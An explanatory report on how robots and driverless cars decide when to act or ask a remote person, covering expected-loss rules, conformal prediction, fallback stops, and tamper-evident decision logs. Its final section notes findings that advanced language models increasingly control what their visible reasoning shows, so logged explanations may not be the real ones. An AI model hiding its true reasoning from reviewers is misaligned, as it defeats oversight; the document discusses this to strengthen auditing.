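A robot's designers have to decide beforehand when it should act alone and when it should call someone, either by writing a rule or by training software that behaves as if it followed one. Many such rules are based on the decision theory principle of choosing the action with the smallest expected loss.

### The smallest expected loss

The software lists the possible states of the scene and gives each one a probability. The designers supply a loss for each action in each state, a number for how bad the result would be. The software multiplies each loss by the probability of that state, adds up the products for each action, and takes the action with the lowest total.

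In an invented example, a driverless car approaches a stopped school bus, and its software estimates a probability of 0.3 that the bus is loading children. Passing a loading bus has a loss of 1,000. Waiting until the bus leaves has a loss of 10, whether or not it is loading. Asking a remote person has a loss of 1, for the short delay and the person's time. The car then passes or waits, depending on the answer.

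| Action | Loss if the bus is loading (0.3) | Loss if it is not (0.7) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 1,000 | 0 | 300 |
| Wait | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ask a person who is always right | 11 | 1 | 4 |

Passing is by far the worst choice, even though the bus is probably not loading, because the outcome would be so bad if it were. Passing is better than waiting only when the probability of loading is below 1%.

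The table also shows that a perfect answer would cut the expected loss from 10 to 3, before counting any loss from asking. Asking therefore makes sense if it adds less than 7 to the loss, including the loss from delay. A question that adds 1 on a quiet morning could easily add more than 7 during a backlog like the one in San Francisco's power cut, and the car would then do better to wait without asking. The car can also get information by looking for a few more seconds with its own cameras, which often adds less to the loss than asking does.

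The single loss of 10 for waiting also rests on unstated assumptions about how long the bus will stand there and what is behind the car. It would be wrong if an ambulance pulled up behind the car.

### When the person is wrong

Suppose the remote person wrongly clears a loading bus with probability e and makes no other errors. Asking then has an expected loss of 1 + 0.3 × (1000e + 10(1 − e)) = 4 + 297e. Asking is better than waiting only when e is below about 2%.

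That is a demanding standard. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) reports that people in robotics sometimes informally put human performance at 95% for a given task, and questions whether that figure is realistic. An agent who wrongly cleared 5% of loading buses would raise the expected loss of asking to about 19, nearly twice that of waiting. An average over all tasks may also overstate the agent's accuracy, because the agent sees only the cases that were hard for the software, and a blurred or badly angled picture is hard for people too.

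*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) gives the general rule for deferral, or handing a decision to a person, when all mistakes are equally serious. The machine should defer only when the person is more likely to be right. That can be true even if the machine has made the best possible use of its data, because the person may have information that the machine lacks. A crossing guard beside the bus has plenty of such information, while a remote agent looking at the car's own camera images may have little beyond a human's experience of buses.

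The losses from different mistakes are rarely equal, though, and this changes the answer. In the example, the car should wait, because waiting can't produce the loss of 1,000. If only accuracy mattered, the car should defer to the agent. An agent who wrongly clears 5% of loading buses would still judge 98.5% of all the buses correctly, while software that always guessed "not loading" would judge 70% correctly.

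Deferring to a person also wastes information if the person's answer replaces the machine's estimate instead of being combined with it. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) demonstrates this with an artificial sorting task in which the machine sees one clue and the person sees another. Neither can sort all the items correctly alone. Even a perfect choice of whom to trust on each item leaves some errors, but combining the two clues removes them all.

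In the bus example, suppose the software starts with a 30% probability that the bus is loading, and an agent who errs 5% of the time answers that it is not. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to about 2.1%. Passing then has an expected loss of 21, so the car should wait despite the answer. Waymo says its vehicles can reject advice, which would be useful in a case like this, but the car in Austin acted on a false "No".

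A company could also ask two people and let the car pass only if both clear it. If each is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both will clear a loading bus in 0.25% of cases. Even if the loss from asking doubles to 2, the expected loss is about 5.7. Safety engineers call this the Swiss cheese model, in which each layer of protection has holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up. Two people looking at the same poor image tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

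### Setting the point at which a robot asks

All of this assumes the 0.3 is accurate. Software is well calibrated if events it assigns a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time, but the language models that now plan many robots' actions are often too confident. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for deciding when a robot should ask, and it works even if the confidence scores are poor.

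Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, were the first to use it with robots that plan through a language model. One of their examples is a kitchen robot with the instruction to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal. Their method works as follows:

1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not on the list.
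2. Before deployment, people mark the correct option in about 400 practice scenes, and the software notes how much confidence the model gave to each correct option.
3. The software sets a threshold that the correct option cleared in the desired share of practice scenes, say 85%, with a small adjustment for the size of the sample.
4. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option whose confidence clears the threshold. If only one is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks a person to choose.

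The options the robot keeps are guaranteed to include the correct one with at least the chosen probability. This guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the language model, because with a weak model more options stay above the threshold and the robot asks for help more often. At the same 85% target in the kitchen, a robot using GPT-3.5 needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for one using Google's PaLM 2.

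The guarantee depends on other conditions. The new scenes have to resemble the practice scenes, in the sense that the order in which they all arrived would not matter. The person has to answer correctly, which brings back the problem with the bus. Ren and colleagues also assumed that the robot could carry out any step it chose, and that the text describing the scene left nothing out. The guarantee is also only an average over all scenes, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes. A car could meet a 95% target while being right about only half the buses in fog, if it was right about every bus in clear weather and fog made up a tenth of the cases.

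In a test with a real arm sorting toy food, the target was for 75% of the robot's plans to be right. The robot got 76% right, compared with 41% when it never asked for help. It asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials, and even with that much help its success rate would be unacceptable for a car.

Later researchers have mostly tried to get the same assurance with fewer questions. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, trained the language model itself to leave fewer options above the threshold. In simulated errands on a small grid, with a 95% target, this cut requests for help from 12.7% of steps to 9.7%. The trained model completed 49.8% of missions without any help. Its requests rose sharply with the target, from 1% of steps at an 85% target to 13.3% at a 96% target.

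Wang and colleagues tried the model on 80 missions with objects that were not in its practice scenes, and it planned 98.1% correctly, with help when it asked. This is encouraging, but the guarantee doesn't cover missions with new objects. The new grids were also smaller, and the robot needed less help on them, so they may have been easier.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, dropped the assumption that the robot can carry out any action it picks. Their software samples ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each, and describes it in words. A second model then picks the ones that fit the instruction, or "none of the above". If it picks one movement, the robot makes it, and if it picks several, the robot asks what the user meant. If it picks only "none of the above", the robot calls for someone to guide the arm. Answering a question takes less effort than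 guiding the arm, so a robot that can tell which kind of help it needs wastes less of people's time. With an 85% target, people had to step in for 5% to 6% of an average run, against 6% to 27% with two older methods.

The design in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most useful of these for a reviewer, because it sets the threshold by whole-task failures. The software runs the robot through a batch of trial tasks at each candidate threshold and counts how many fail. It keeps a threshold only if a robot whose true failure rate was at the permitted limit would be unlikely to have so few failures. Of the thresholds it keeps, it chooses the one at which the robot asks least often.

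The robot reached its target in 11 of 12 simulated settings, and asked for help at between 21% and 49% of decision points, depending on the underlying model. With one of the three models, asking equally often but at random moments lowered the success rate by 6.5 percentage points, so the timing of the robot's questions matters, not just the help it receives. However, the "expert" that answered was another trained program, and nobody yet knows how well the method would work with a tired person answering instead.

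The targets in these three later studies run from 35% to 96%. The bus example needs better than 99% before passing makes sense.

### Single steps and whole jobs

A company that reports how often its robots ask for help can change the figure greatly by choosing what to count. The clearest evidence comes from office work. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) analysed a multinational company's purchasing records to find out how much of the work software could do without a person. The records cover 251,734 purchases and about 1.6 million events, from creating an order to clearing the invoice.

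One rule sends a decision to a person if the situation has come up fewer than 50 times before, if a lot of money is at stake, or if the next step is too hard to predict. It measures unpredictability as entropy in bits, where two bits is the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely next steps.

With the limit at 2 bits, software could handle 72.2% of steps alone but only 49.6% of whole cases, because a single step over the limit brings a person into the case. At 1.5 bits, the shares fell to 53.3% of steps and 7.1% of whole cases. The drop came largely from 33 common situations, such as recording an invoice, which made up about 13% of decisions in the later records but appeared in 69% of cases.

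An agent that is allowed to finish a case alone may still make mistakes. Pal and Bhattacharya built a simple agent from the earlier records and tested it on the later ones, with the limit set at 2 bits. It completed 16.1% of cases without human involvement and with every step matching what the staff had done. The share completed correctly could be higher, because a mismatch isn't always a mistake. The staff may have had two good options or chosen badly themselves.

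The robot arm that sorted toy food completed 42% of its steps without help, but only 8% of its trials. The same arithmetic applies to vehicles. A company can truthfully say that its vehicles make nearly every decision themselves even if most journeys need a person at some point. A forum deciding how many remote staff the company needs should therefore ask what share of journeys are completed without help.

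### Permission to break a rule

So far, the robot has chosen among actions that the law allows, or would allow if the bus were empty. But sometimes every good action breaks a rule. For example, a fallen tree may block the lane so that the only way around it is across a solid line. Most drivers would check for oncoming traffic and then cross.

Engineers handle conflicts between rules with a rulebook, which ranks the rules by importance. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes the approach in a survey of ways to build traffic law into software. Avoiding a collision ranks above keeping to the lane, so the planner may leave the lane to avoid a collision but may not collide to stay in it. In one version, every rule belongs to a class and the classes form a single order, so the software can always determine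 which of two rules takes priority. With some of the logics that engineers use to write the rules, the software can also measure how badly a path breaks them, so the planner can choose to cross the lane line by half a metre instead of two.

Ranking the rules avoids having to decide how many minutes of delay equal one injury. It also lets a reviewer check the robot's decision against an order that was set before the incident. But it is hard to know which rules apply. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to match 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law to the driving situations they cover. The method found about 95% of the correct matches, but nearly a quarter of the matches it made were wrong.

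Exceptions are just as troublesome, because nobody can list them all. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) leave some exceptions to be dealt with after the vehicle has acted. They rewrote the junction rules of the UK's Highway Code in a restricted English that a computer can execute, and tested them in a small traffic simulation. Monitoring programs record each apparent violation, and separate "validators" then check whether it falls under an exception or deserves a penalty. The simulation assumes every sensor reading is correct, so it can't show how the scheme would handle a car that broke a rule because it misread the road.

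Germany's Road Traffic Act, as published by the federal justice ministry, requires driverless vehicles to have a human technical supervisor, who can switch the vehicle off and approve particular manoeuvres. Under section 1e, a car that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule must first stop safely, then propose a way to continue and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must refuse and stay safely stopped.

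The German procedure is stricter than the emergency rule for pilots, who may break a rule first and explain later. The difference is reasonable because a car can usually stop and a plane can't. The procedure suits the fallen tree well, but it is no use when a cyclist falls in front of the car and crossing the line is the only way to avoid them, because there is no time for anyone to approve it. Even when there is time to ask, the supervisor can be wrong, and requests will queue if a storm brings down forty trees at once.

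The best part of the design is that the car can refuse a manoeuvre. An unsafe one goes ahead only if both the supervisor and the car approve it, and the car at least has up-to-date information about the road.

### When stopping is dangerous

In every scheme described so far, the robot stops when nothing else works. Engineers call this a fallback stop. The term in regulations is a minimal or mitigated risk condition, and in the German Act it is a minimal-risk state, in which the car stops in the safest place it can find and turns on its hazard lights. The word "minimal" implies a comparison, because stopping is supposed to be less risky than carrying on, and whether it is depends on where the car is.

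Jian and colleagues list two recent cases in which stopping was a poor choice. A Waymo car stopped illegally and hindered emergency crews, and one of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stopped inside a junction and caused long queues. Moving to a safe place can also cause harm. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise car that had just hit a pedestrian dragged her along the road while trying to pull over.

During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at the same time. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of driverless cars, said such vehicles generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure. He saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the episode an "operational management failure" (Fortune, 2025). Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to their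 depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive.

A legal scholar writing for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing a jam like that requires moving the cars in a certain order, which is hard if the software and the remote staff treat each car as a separate problem.

The expected-loss rule also fails to account for many robots making the same choice at once. A car that stops in a traffic lane might reasonably assign stopping a loss of 10. If a hundred cars stop on the same few streets, they do far more than a hundred times the damage because nobody can get past, but each car still calculates a loss of 10. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the worst case, in which hundreds of frozen robotaxis obstruct the streets during an earthquake, flood or fire. A car can't calculate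 the combined loss from its own cameras, so the operator would have to send each car a higher loss for stopping as the number of stopped cars nearby rose, or take the decision away from the cars altogether.

Stopping is not always safe for a robot. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a warning system whose alerts could, for example, make a small drone hover. Hovering is a sensible fallback only while the battery lasts. A robot helping a patient out of bed cannot safely stop halfway.

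### If the numbers are guesses

One objection to this method is that somebody made up the numbers. Under the severe uncertainty that Schiaffonati describes, there are no reliable probabilities to use in the calculation. The losses are even more open to this objection, because they are value judgments as well as estimates. If a company set the loss of waiting at 400 instead of 10, its software would choose to pass a bus that may be loading rather than wait behind it, and the decision would look just as mathematical.

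The objection is right about the numbers, but some decisions hardly depend on them. In the bus example, where the designer set the loss from passing a loading bus at 1,000, passing is worse than waiting at any probability of loading above 1%. If that probability is 0.3, passing is worse at any loss above about 33, so the designer's figure could be thirty times too high without changing the choice. The decision whether to ask is much more sensitive to the numbers. If the loss from a wrong pass is really 10,000, the remote person's error rate has to be below 0.2%, instead of 2%, for asking to be worthwhile. Designers can find out in advance which of their guesses affect the decision, and a forum could fairly expect them to have done so.

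Where the guesses do matter, a designer can impose a hard limit that no calculation overrides. Pal and Bhattacharya's rule sends any rare or expensive purchase to a person, however predictable the next step looks. For the car, the limit might be never to pass a loading school bus. As stated, that limit doesn't help, because the car is never completely certain whether a bus is loading. The designer would have to choose how probable loading must be before the limit applies, and that threshold is another guess.

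It is better to base the limit on something the car can detect reliably, such as any stopped school bus. The car would then wait behind some empty buses. This is 6 units worse per bus than asking a person who is always right, but almost no worse than asking one who is wrong 2% of the time. That seems worth accepting to avoid a small chance of killing a child. But hard limits only cover dangers that somebody thought of, and they can conflict, as when a fire engine comes up behind the waiting car.

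Another reply is to replace the guess about the remote staff's error rate with a cautious upper bound. The company can test agents on recordings of loading buses, mixed with other buses so that the answer isn't always the same. If agents mistakenly cleared 2% of loading buses, they would have just under a 5% chance of judging 149 loading buses in a row correctly, so a clean run of 149 is fair evidence that the true rate is below 2%. Similar evidence for a rate below 0.2% would take a clean run of about 1,500. A company with thousands of cars should easily find enough footage. Liu and colleagues apply the same kind of test to their thresholds.

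The drone's warning system can keep the share of dangerous moments it misses below any chosen limit, but a lower limit can cause more false alarms, and people who get too many false alarms tend to ignore them. The guarantee also holds only for situations like the ones in the test. It therefore fails under the severe uncertainty that worries Schiaffonati, which largely means not knowing whether the next situation will be like those.

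A robot can also be restricted to places where its uncertainty estimates are reliable. German law allows driverless cars to operate only in approved areas of public road, and most companies start with a limited set of streets anyway. A small area makes it easier to collect practice scenes that resemble the real ones, as conformal prediction requires, and gives engineers a chance of having seen most of the situations that can arise there.

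Conditions can change within a mapped area, however. When the power cut happened, Waymo's cars were on streets where they had been carrying passengers for years. A narrow domain therefore has to be limited by conditions as well as place, such as working traffic lights and a working phone network, and someone who can see the whole fleet has to decide when those conditions no longer hold.

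## What a robot must record and how the record is protected

A reviewer can check a robot's thresholds and guesses only if the robot stored them when it acted. The reviewer needs a log of what the robot sensed, what it concluded and how confidently, which options it compared, whom it asked, what it did, and which version of its software was running. The version matters because a company can replace the software on every car it owns during an investigation, and the reviewer has to know which program made the decision.

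### One entry for the Austin car

A log entry for the Waymo car that passed the loading school bus in Austin might have looked like the one below. The NTSB reported the facts marked with its name, and the rest are invented. The losses, 1,000 for passing a loading bus and 10 for waiting, come from the earlier bus example.

| Field | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Date and place | 12 January 2026, about 7:55 a.m., East Oltorf Street | NTSB |
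| Exact time of the decision | 07:55:23.4 | Invented |
| Software version | Driving software 5.2.1 | Invented |
| Sensed | Large stationary vehicle; flashing light in 3 of the last 10 camera frames | Invented |
| Belief before asking | 30% that the bus is loading | Invented |
| Question to remote assistance | "is this a school bus with active signals?" | NTSB |
| Picture sent with the question | Front camera frame, taken at 07:55:09.1 | Invented |
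| Answer | "No", from an agent in Novi, Michigan | NTSB |
| Assumed error rate of agents | Wrongly clear 1% of loading buses | Invented |
| Belief after the answer | 0.4% that the bus is loading | Invented |
| Options compared | Pass: expected loss 4. Wait: expected loss 10 | Invented |
| Action | Drives past the bus | NTSB |

With an entry like this, a reviewer could quickly identify the assumed error rate as the weak point. The agent's "No" lowered the estimate from 30% to 0.4% only because the software assumed that agents wrongly clear 1% of loading buses. By the same calculation, the car would have kept waiting at any error rate above about 2.4%. The reviewer would then ask Waymo where the 1% came from, whereas a log without that figure would show only the agent's mistake.

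If the log also keeps the exact frame the agent saw, a reviewer can distinguish a careless answer from a reasonable reading of a bad image. The frame's timestamp would show whether the agent was looking at an out-of-date scene, as the senator's office suspected.

### The ethical black box

Large aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958, and a modern one stores more than 1,000 kinds of measurement. The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued that robots need an equivalent, which they named an ethical black box. They called it ethical because they think it would be irresponsible to put a social robot (one that interacts with people) into use without a recorder. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) wrote a first draft of an open standard for it in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*.

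In the draft, data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder can't affect how the robot behaves. Winfield and colleagues would also like a robot to be able to answer a user who asks why it just did something. They admit that this would break the one-way rule, because the robot would have to read its own recorder.

The recorder holds three types of record. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a person responsible for it, with a phone number. Another gives the number of stored data records and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest are data records, which describe what the robot was doing and have fields for sensor readings, sound clips, camera frames, text commands and the reason for a decision. The draft has separate fields for the position a motor was told to reach and the position it reached, so an investigator can tell a bad command from a broken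 motor. When the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

Almost all of these fields are optional. A record of the robot's activity needs little more than timestamps and a checksum, a short code calculated from the contents that reveals accidental damage. Camera fields have to be optional because some robots have no cameras, but the draft also makes the reason for a decision and the robot's version number optional. A manufacturer could therefore comply with the draft while giving a reviewer almost no information beyond the timestamps.

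The checksum does not protect the record against deliberate edits, because whoever makes them can calculate a new checksum. The draft also calls for a 64-bit checksum in a field that holds only 32 bits. The draft is labelled version 0.1 and was meant to collect comments.

Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, used a recorder in a staged accident. In February 2024, volunteers in Bristol acted out an incident in a mock warehouse. One, playing "Paul", wore a powered frame on his arms that helped him lift boxes. Paul got into a scuffle with a co-worker, "Mike", who fell and accused Paul of using the frame's strength to push him. Paul denied it, ignored advice to take a break and went back to lifting alone, and a box fell on his face. He said the frame had stopped responding, but his manager thought he had been too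 upset to control it.

Two volunteer investigators, who had seen none of this, interviewed everyone and then read the log. It held twelve values for each second, covering muscle sensors on the upper arms, the commands sent to the elbow motors, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. The log settled the question of the falling box. Every value had dropped to zero at the time of the fall, so the frame had lost power and Paul was right. (The organisers had cut the power deliberately, at a safe moment.)

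The scuffle was harder to resolve. The log had no record of arm movement at the time, which favoured Paul, but an unplanned fault had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of the recorder that day, so the investigators had low confidence in their conclusion. They recommended an alarm to warn the wearer if those sensors fail.

That accidental fault is the most useful part of the exercise, because it removed the data on the point that the witnesses disputed. Even a complete log might not have been enough, because a recorder that takes one reading a second can miss a shove. A loss of power is also about the easiest thing to find in a log. The exercise didn't test whether a log can explain a robot's choice, since this machine mostly follows its wearer's muscles.

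### Storing the reasons

*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) presents a design that routinely logs the reasons for a robot's actions. Ten times a second, the robot's software stores each detected object with the sensor readings behind the detection, the conclusions it drew, the action it chose, the alternatives, and the conditions under which it would have chosen differently.

In one simulated warehouse scene, the robot stopped because a worker was 1.5 metres away and it estimated the collision risk at 0.70. According to its log, it would have slowed down if the worker had been at least 2 metres away, and carried on if the risk had been below 0.2. Such statements are useful because a reviewer can test them, for example by placing a simulated worker at 2.1 metres and checking that the robot slows rather than stops.

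The amount of storage needed seems manageable. Temel estimates 2 to 5 kilobytes per decision, or 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes per robot per day. At that rate, six months of records from a fleet of 3,000, the size of Waymo's in February 2026, would take up one to two petabytes before compression. A robot on a busy street would have more to record than one in a warehouse, and raw camera footage would need far more space. But a company that already runs thousands of driverless cars should be able to store the reasons for their decisions.

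Temel reports that a reviewer could reconstruct 98.1% of 500 simulated decisions, but also counts 23 failures, which would make the rate 95.4%. Both figures are less informative than they appear because they largely reflect the failure rates built into the simulation, which cut off 2% of the reasons and lost 2.5% of the alternative conditions. A decision also counts as reconstructable whenever the log contains an action, some alternatives and a reason, even if the reason is wrong.

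### What the rules require

Most legal rules about recording began with crashes. An ordinary car's event data recorder typically saves data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, as Chen and Hynd (2025) explain in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a project summary for the UK transport department. A collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may leave no record. In the US, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) December 2024 rule, *Event Data Recorders*, extends the data saved from before a crash from 5 seconds at two readings a second to 20 seconds at ten. This gives an investigator about 200 readings of each measurement instead of 10, but they cover the car's motion and controls, not how a driving computer interpreted the road.

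In June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle standards forum approved a broader rule for driverless vehicles, UN Regulation No. 185, along with a parallel global regulation. Vehicles must carry a data storage system that makes safety-related data available for oversight, according to UN News in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Separately, manufacturers must monitor and report how their vehicles perform.

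The recorder is meant to keep two kinds of data. UN guidance, summarised in *DSSAD guidance document* by the regulation-tracking service GlobalAutoRegs, calls for a time-stamped note whenever the driving system switches on or off, leaves the conditions it was designed for, or begins a fallback. A collision or other triggering event also starts a more detailed recording of the vehicle's motion and sensor information. Chen and Hynd add that the recorder should show whether the system prompted a person to take over and whether a sensor or other part had failed.

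Late in the drafting, in April, the UN working group on recorders agreed on a proposed correction that would make images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describes a later round of changes that revised the recording specifications before the June vote, so the seven-second figure may not be final.

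Even with images, such a recorder might have recorded little in Austin, because the car didn't crash or make a fallback stop. Unless passing a loading bus counted as a trigger, the record might show only that the driving system was on. If it did count, seven seconds could still be too short to include the moment when the car sent its question to remote staff. The guidance summary doesn't list such questions among its events either. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group decided around 2022 that the recorder was mainly for monitoring safety and establishing when the system was in control, and that use in liability cases was secondary.

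The guidance is better on access. Under the provisions in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, anyone retrieving the data must be able to use an interface that follows a public standard, so an investigator should not have to depend on the manufacturer's own equipment. As of February 2026, the working group had not settled whether the recorder must survive a fire, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026).

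UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July 2026, and the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. It could take effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that object or choose not to apply it. The United States takes part through the parallel global regulation. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country has to put that text through its own national process before it can become law there, and can decline to adopt it but must give a reason.

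In the European Union, two other laws matter more for robots in factories and hospitals. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs that let someone trace how they functioned, and Temel cites a retention period of six months. As adopted in 2024, the Act would have applied this duty to AI in products such as machinery from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date by up to a year.

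The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027 and covers machines whose behaviour can change through learning. Their safety software must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. The log of safety software versions must be kept for five years. Both records exist solely to show a national authority, when it makes a reasoned request, that the machine meets the rules. The regulation gives an injured worker no right to see the decision data.

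The United States has a larger gap. In 2026 the NTSB completed its investigation of fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, which still requires the driver to watch the road. It noted that there are no federal rules on what cars with such systems must record, and that manufacturers never learn about some crashes. It also recommended specific data for these cars to record. A manufacturer that hasn't heard of a crash can't save the data before the car is scrapped.

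The first dispute is often over who was in control. In July 2026, investigators of a Tesla crash established that the driver had overridden the system. Such a finding changes who is accountable for the crash, and it is hard to make confidently unless the car has recorded both the driver's inputs and the state of the software.

### Making changes visible

A record is of little use if the company under review can quietly edit it. Engineers can make edits detectable, though not impossible. The basic tool is a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The smallest change to the text produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. A common version, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. The codes in this three-entry log are shorter and invented.

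| Entry | Contents | Code of the entry before | Code of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Car asks if the bus has active signals | none | 3f9a |
| 2 | Agent answers "No" | 3f9a | b27c |
| 3 | Car drives past the bus | b27c | 81d0 |

The software calculates each entry's code from that entry's contents and the previous entry's code, which links the entries in a hash chain. Suppose somebody later changes the agent's answer in entry 2 to "Yes", to make it look as if the car ignored good advice. Entry 2 then produces a different code, say 5e41, but entry 3 still contains b27c. Anyone who repeats the calculation will see that the two codes don't match.

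The forger could also recalculate entry 3 and every entry after it, which takes a computer very little time. A hash chain therefore gives poor protection against the company that holds the whole log, though it works well against someone who can alter only part of it. It also can't show that someone has removed the latest entries, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain.

The remedy is to store the latest code where the company cannot change it. If the car had sent 81d0 to a regulator at eight o'clock that morning, no rewritten chain would match it. The regulator would have had only a few characters to store and would have learned nothing about the log's contents. The code has to leave the company before anyone there has a reason to change the log.

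A digital signature shows that a record came from the holder of a secret key. The recorder uses this key to sign each code, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the company holds the secret key, it can sign a forgery, so the key should be in a sealed chip that the company can't read, or an outside body should add its own signature and the time.

A fleet produces too many entries for a reviewer to check one long chain every time. A Merkle tree solves this by combining codes in pairs. With three entries, the software calculates codes A, B and C, one for each entry. It combines A and B into D, then D and C into a final code, R, which the company sends to the regulator. To prove later that entry 2 was in the log, the company gives the reviewer entry 2 and codes A and C. The reviewer calculates B from the entry, D from A and B, and R from D and C, then compares this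 R with the one the regulator holds.

Entries 1 and 3 stay private. Someone could otherwise guess a short entry such as "No" by trying likely answers, so the software first adds random characters to each entry. The company has to supply only about 20 codes to prove that an entry belongs to a set of a million, and a single final code can cover every car in the fleet for that minute.

These protections don't make an entry accurate. If the camera missed the flashing lights, the log will preserve that mistake. Reviewers also can't use the codes to detect an event that the car never recorded. Numbering the entries and writing one at fixed intervals, even when nothing happens, would at least expose a gap like the missing muscle readings in Bristol. A recorder that overwrites its oldest entries can keep the chain going if it saves the code of the last entry it erased.

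### One missing field

Protecting a log is pointless if it never held the information that a reviewer needs. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what a log must contain before a reviewer can reach a defensible verdict. They wrote about software agents, programs built on language models that send emails or query databases on their own, but their five dimensions suit a robot just as well:

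- Action recoverability: does the log hold each important action in enough detail to reconstruct it?
- Lifecycle coverage: does it include the context, such as failed attempts, retries and approvals?
- Policy checkability: can a reviewer determine from the log whether the agent kept to a given rule?
- Responsibility attribution: can a reviewer trace who or what was responsible, including anyone who delegated the task?
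- Evidence integrity: can a reviewer trust that nobody has altered the log?

They grade a log's integrity from zero to three. A log that someone can change without detection gets zero, an append-only log gets one, a hash chain gets two, and a signed log gets three. The draft ethical black box would probably get zero. Most existing approaches for software agents probably would too, since only two of the earlier approaches that Nian and colleagues compared protected their records against tampering.

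Their proof concerns the third dimension. If checking a rule requires certain fields, and one of those fields is missing from every relevant entry, the check has no answer, however many other events the log contains. Nian and colleagues call this outcome "undecidable", as distinct from "complied" and "violated", and concede that the result is not deep.

The bus example shows why. Suppose Waymo had a rule that a car may pass a stopped school bus only after an agent has said that the signals are off. On Monday the agent answers that they are off, and on Tuesday that they are on, and the car drives past both times. If the log leaves out the answers, the entries for the two days are identical, and no amount of data about speed and steering would show that the car kept the rule on Monday but broke it on Tuesday.

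Before a robot goes into use, its designers should identify the rules a reviewer will want to check and use them to decide which fields to record. This is possible only for rules that a computer can check. A duty to drive with reasonable care, for example, has no fixed list of fields, which is one reason to store the raw sensor data as well.

Nian and colleagues measured how much such logging slows a system down, a concern companies sometimes raise. They tested Aegis, a program that intercepts each action of a software agent, checks it against a set of rules, and then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. Aegis also writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 actions, the whole process added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of the actions.

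A car at 35 miles per hour travels about 13 centimetres in 8.3 milliseconds. That delay is trivial in a decision about whether to pass a bus, but it might matter before every small steering correction. A robot can avoid the delay by writing the log while it acts instead of beforehand. Nobody has measured Aegis on a robot, and the 8.3-millisecond figure comes from people who helped build the program.

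Aegis was also weaker on responsibility because it recorded which program carried out an action, but not the full chain of programs and people who had passed the task along. This is another example of Bovens's problem of many hands. For a driverless car, the chain would have to include the person who wrote the question and the person who trained the agent.

### Reasons that may not be the real ones

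The invented entry for the Austin car is easy to follow because the car's software works with explicit probabilities and losses. Many robots have no such numbers to store. A neural network can turn camera images into steering commands through millions of internal calculations, and a company could save every one of them and still leave a reviewer unable to tell why the robot steered as it did. Temel deals with this by dividing the software into stages and storing each stage's result. But if a neural network processes the images, the log can show that the robot detected a pedestrian but not what in the image led to the detection.

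Robots that plan with a language model can log their reasoning in ordinary English, but that reasoning may not explain what they did. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. If a robot's log contains the sentence "I waited because a child might cross", a reviewer can't assume that this is why the robot waited.

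Replaying a decision is more reliable than relying on a written explanation of it. If the log holds the sensor data and the software version, engineers can run the same program on the same scene with one thing changed. In the Austin case, they could test Shepardson's explanation that the vehicles passing the bus prompted the car's question by removing those vehicles and seeing whether the car still sent it. A replay works only if the software behaves the same way each time it gets the same data, and the reviewer has to rely on the company to run it or give an outsider access. Even so, the ability to replay decisions is a good reason to value the raw data and the version number above any written explanation.

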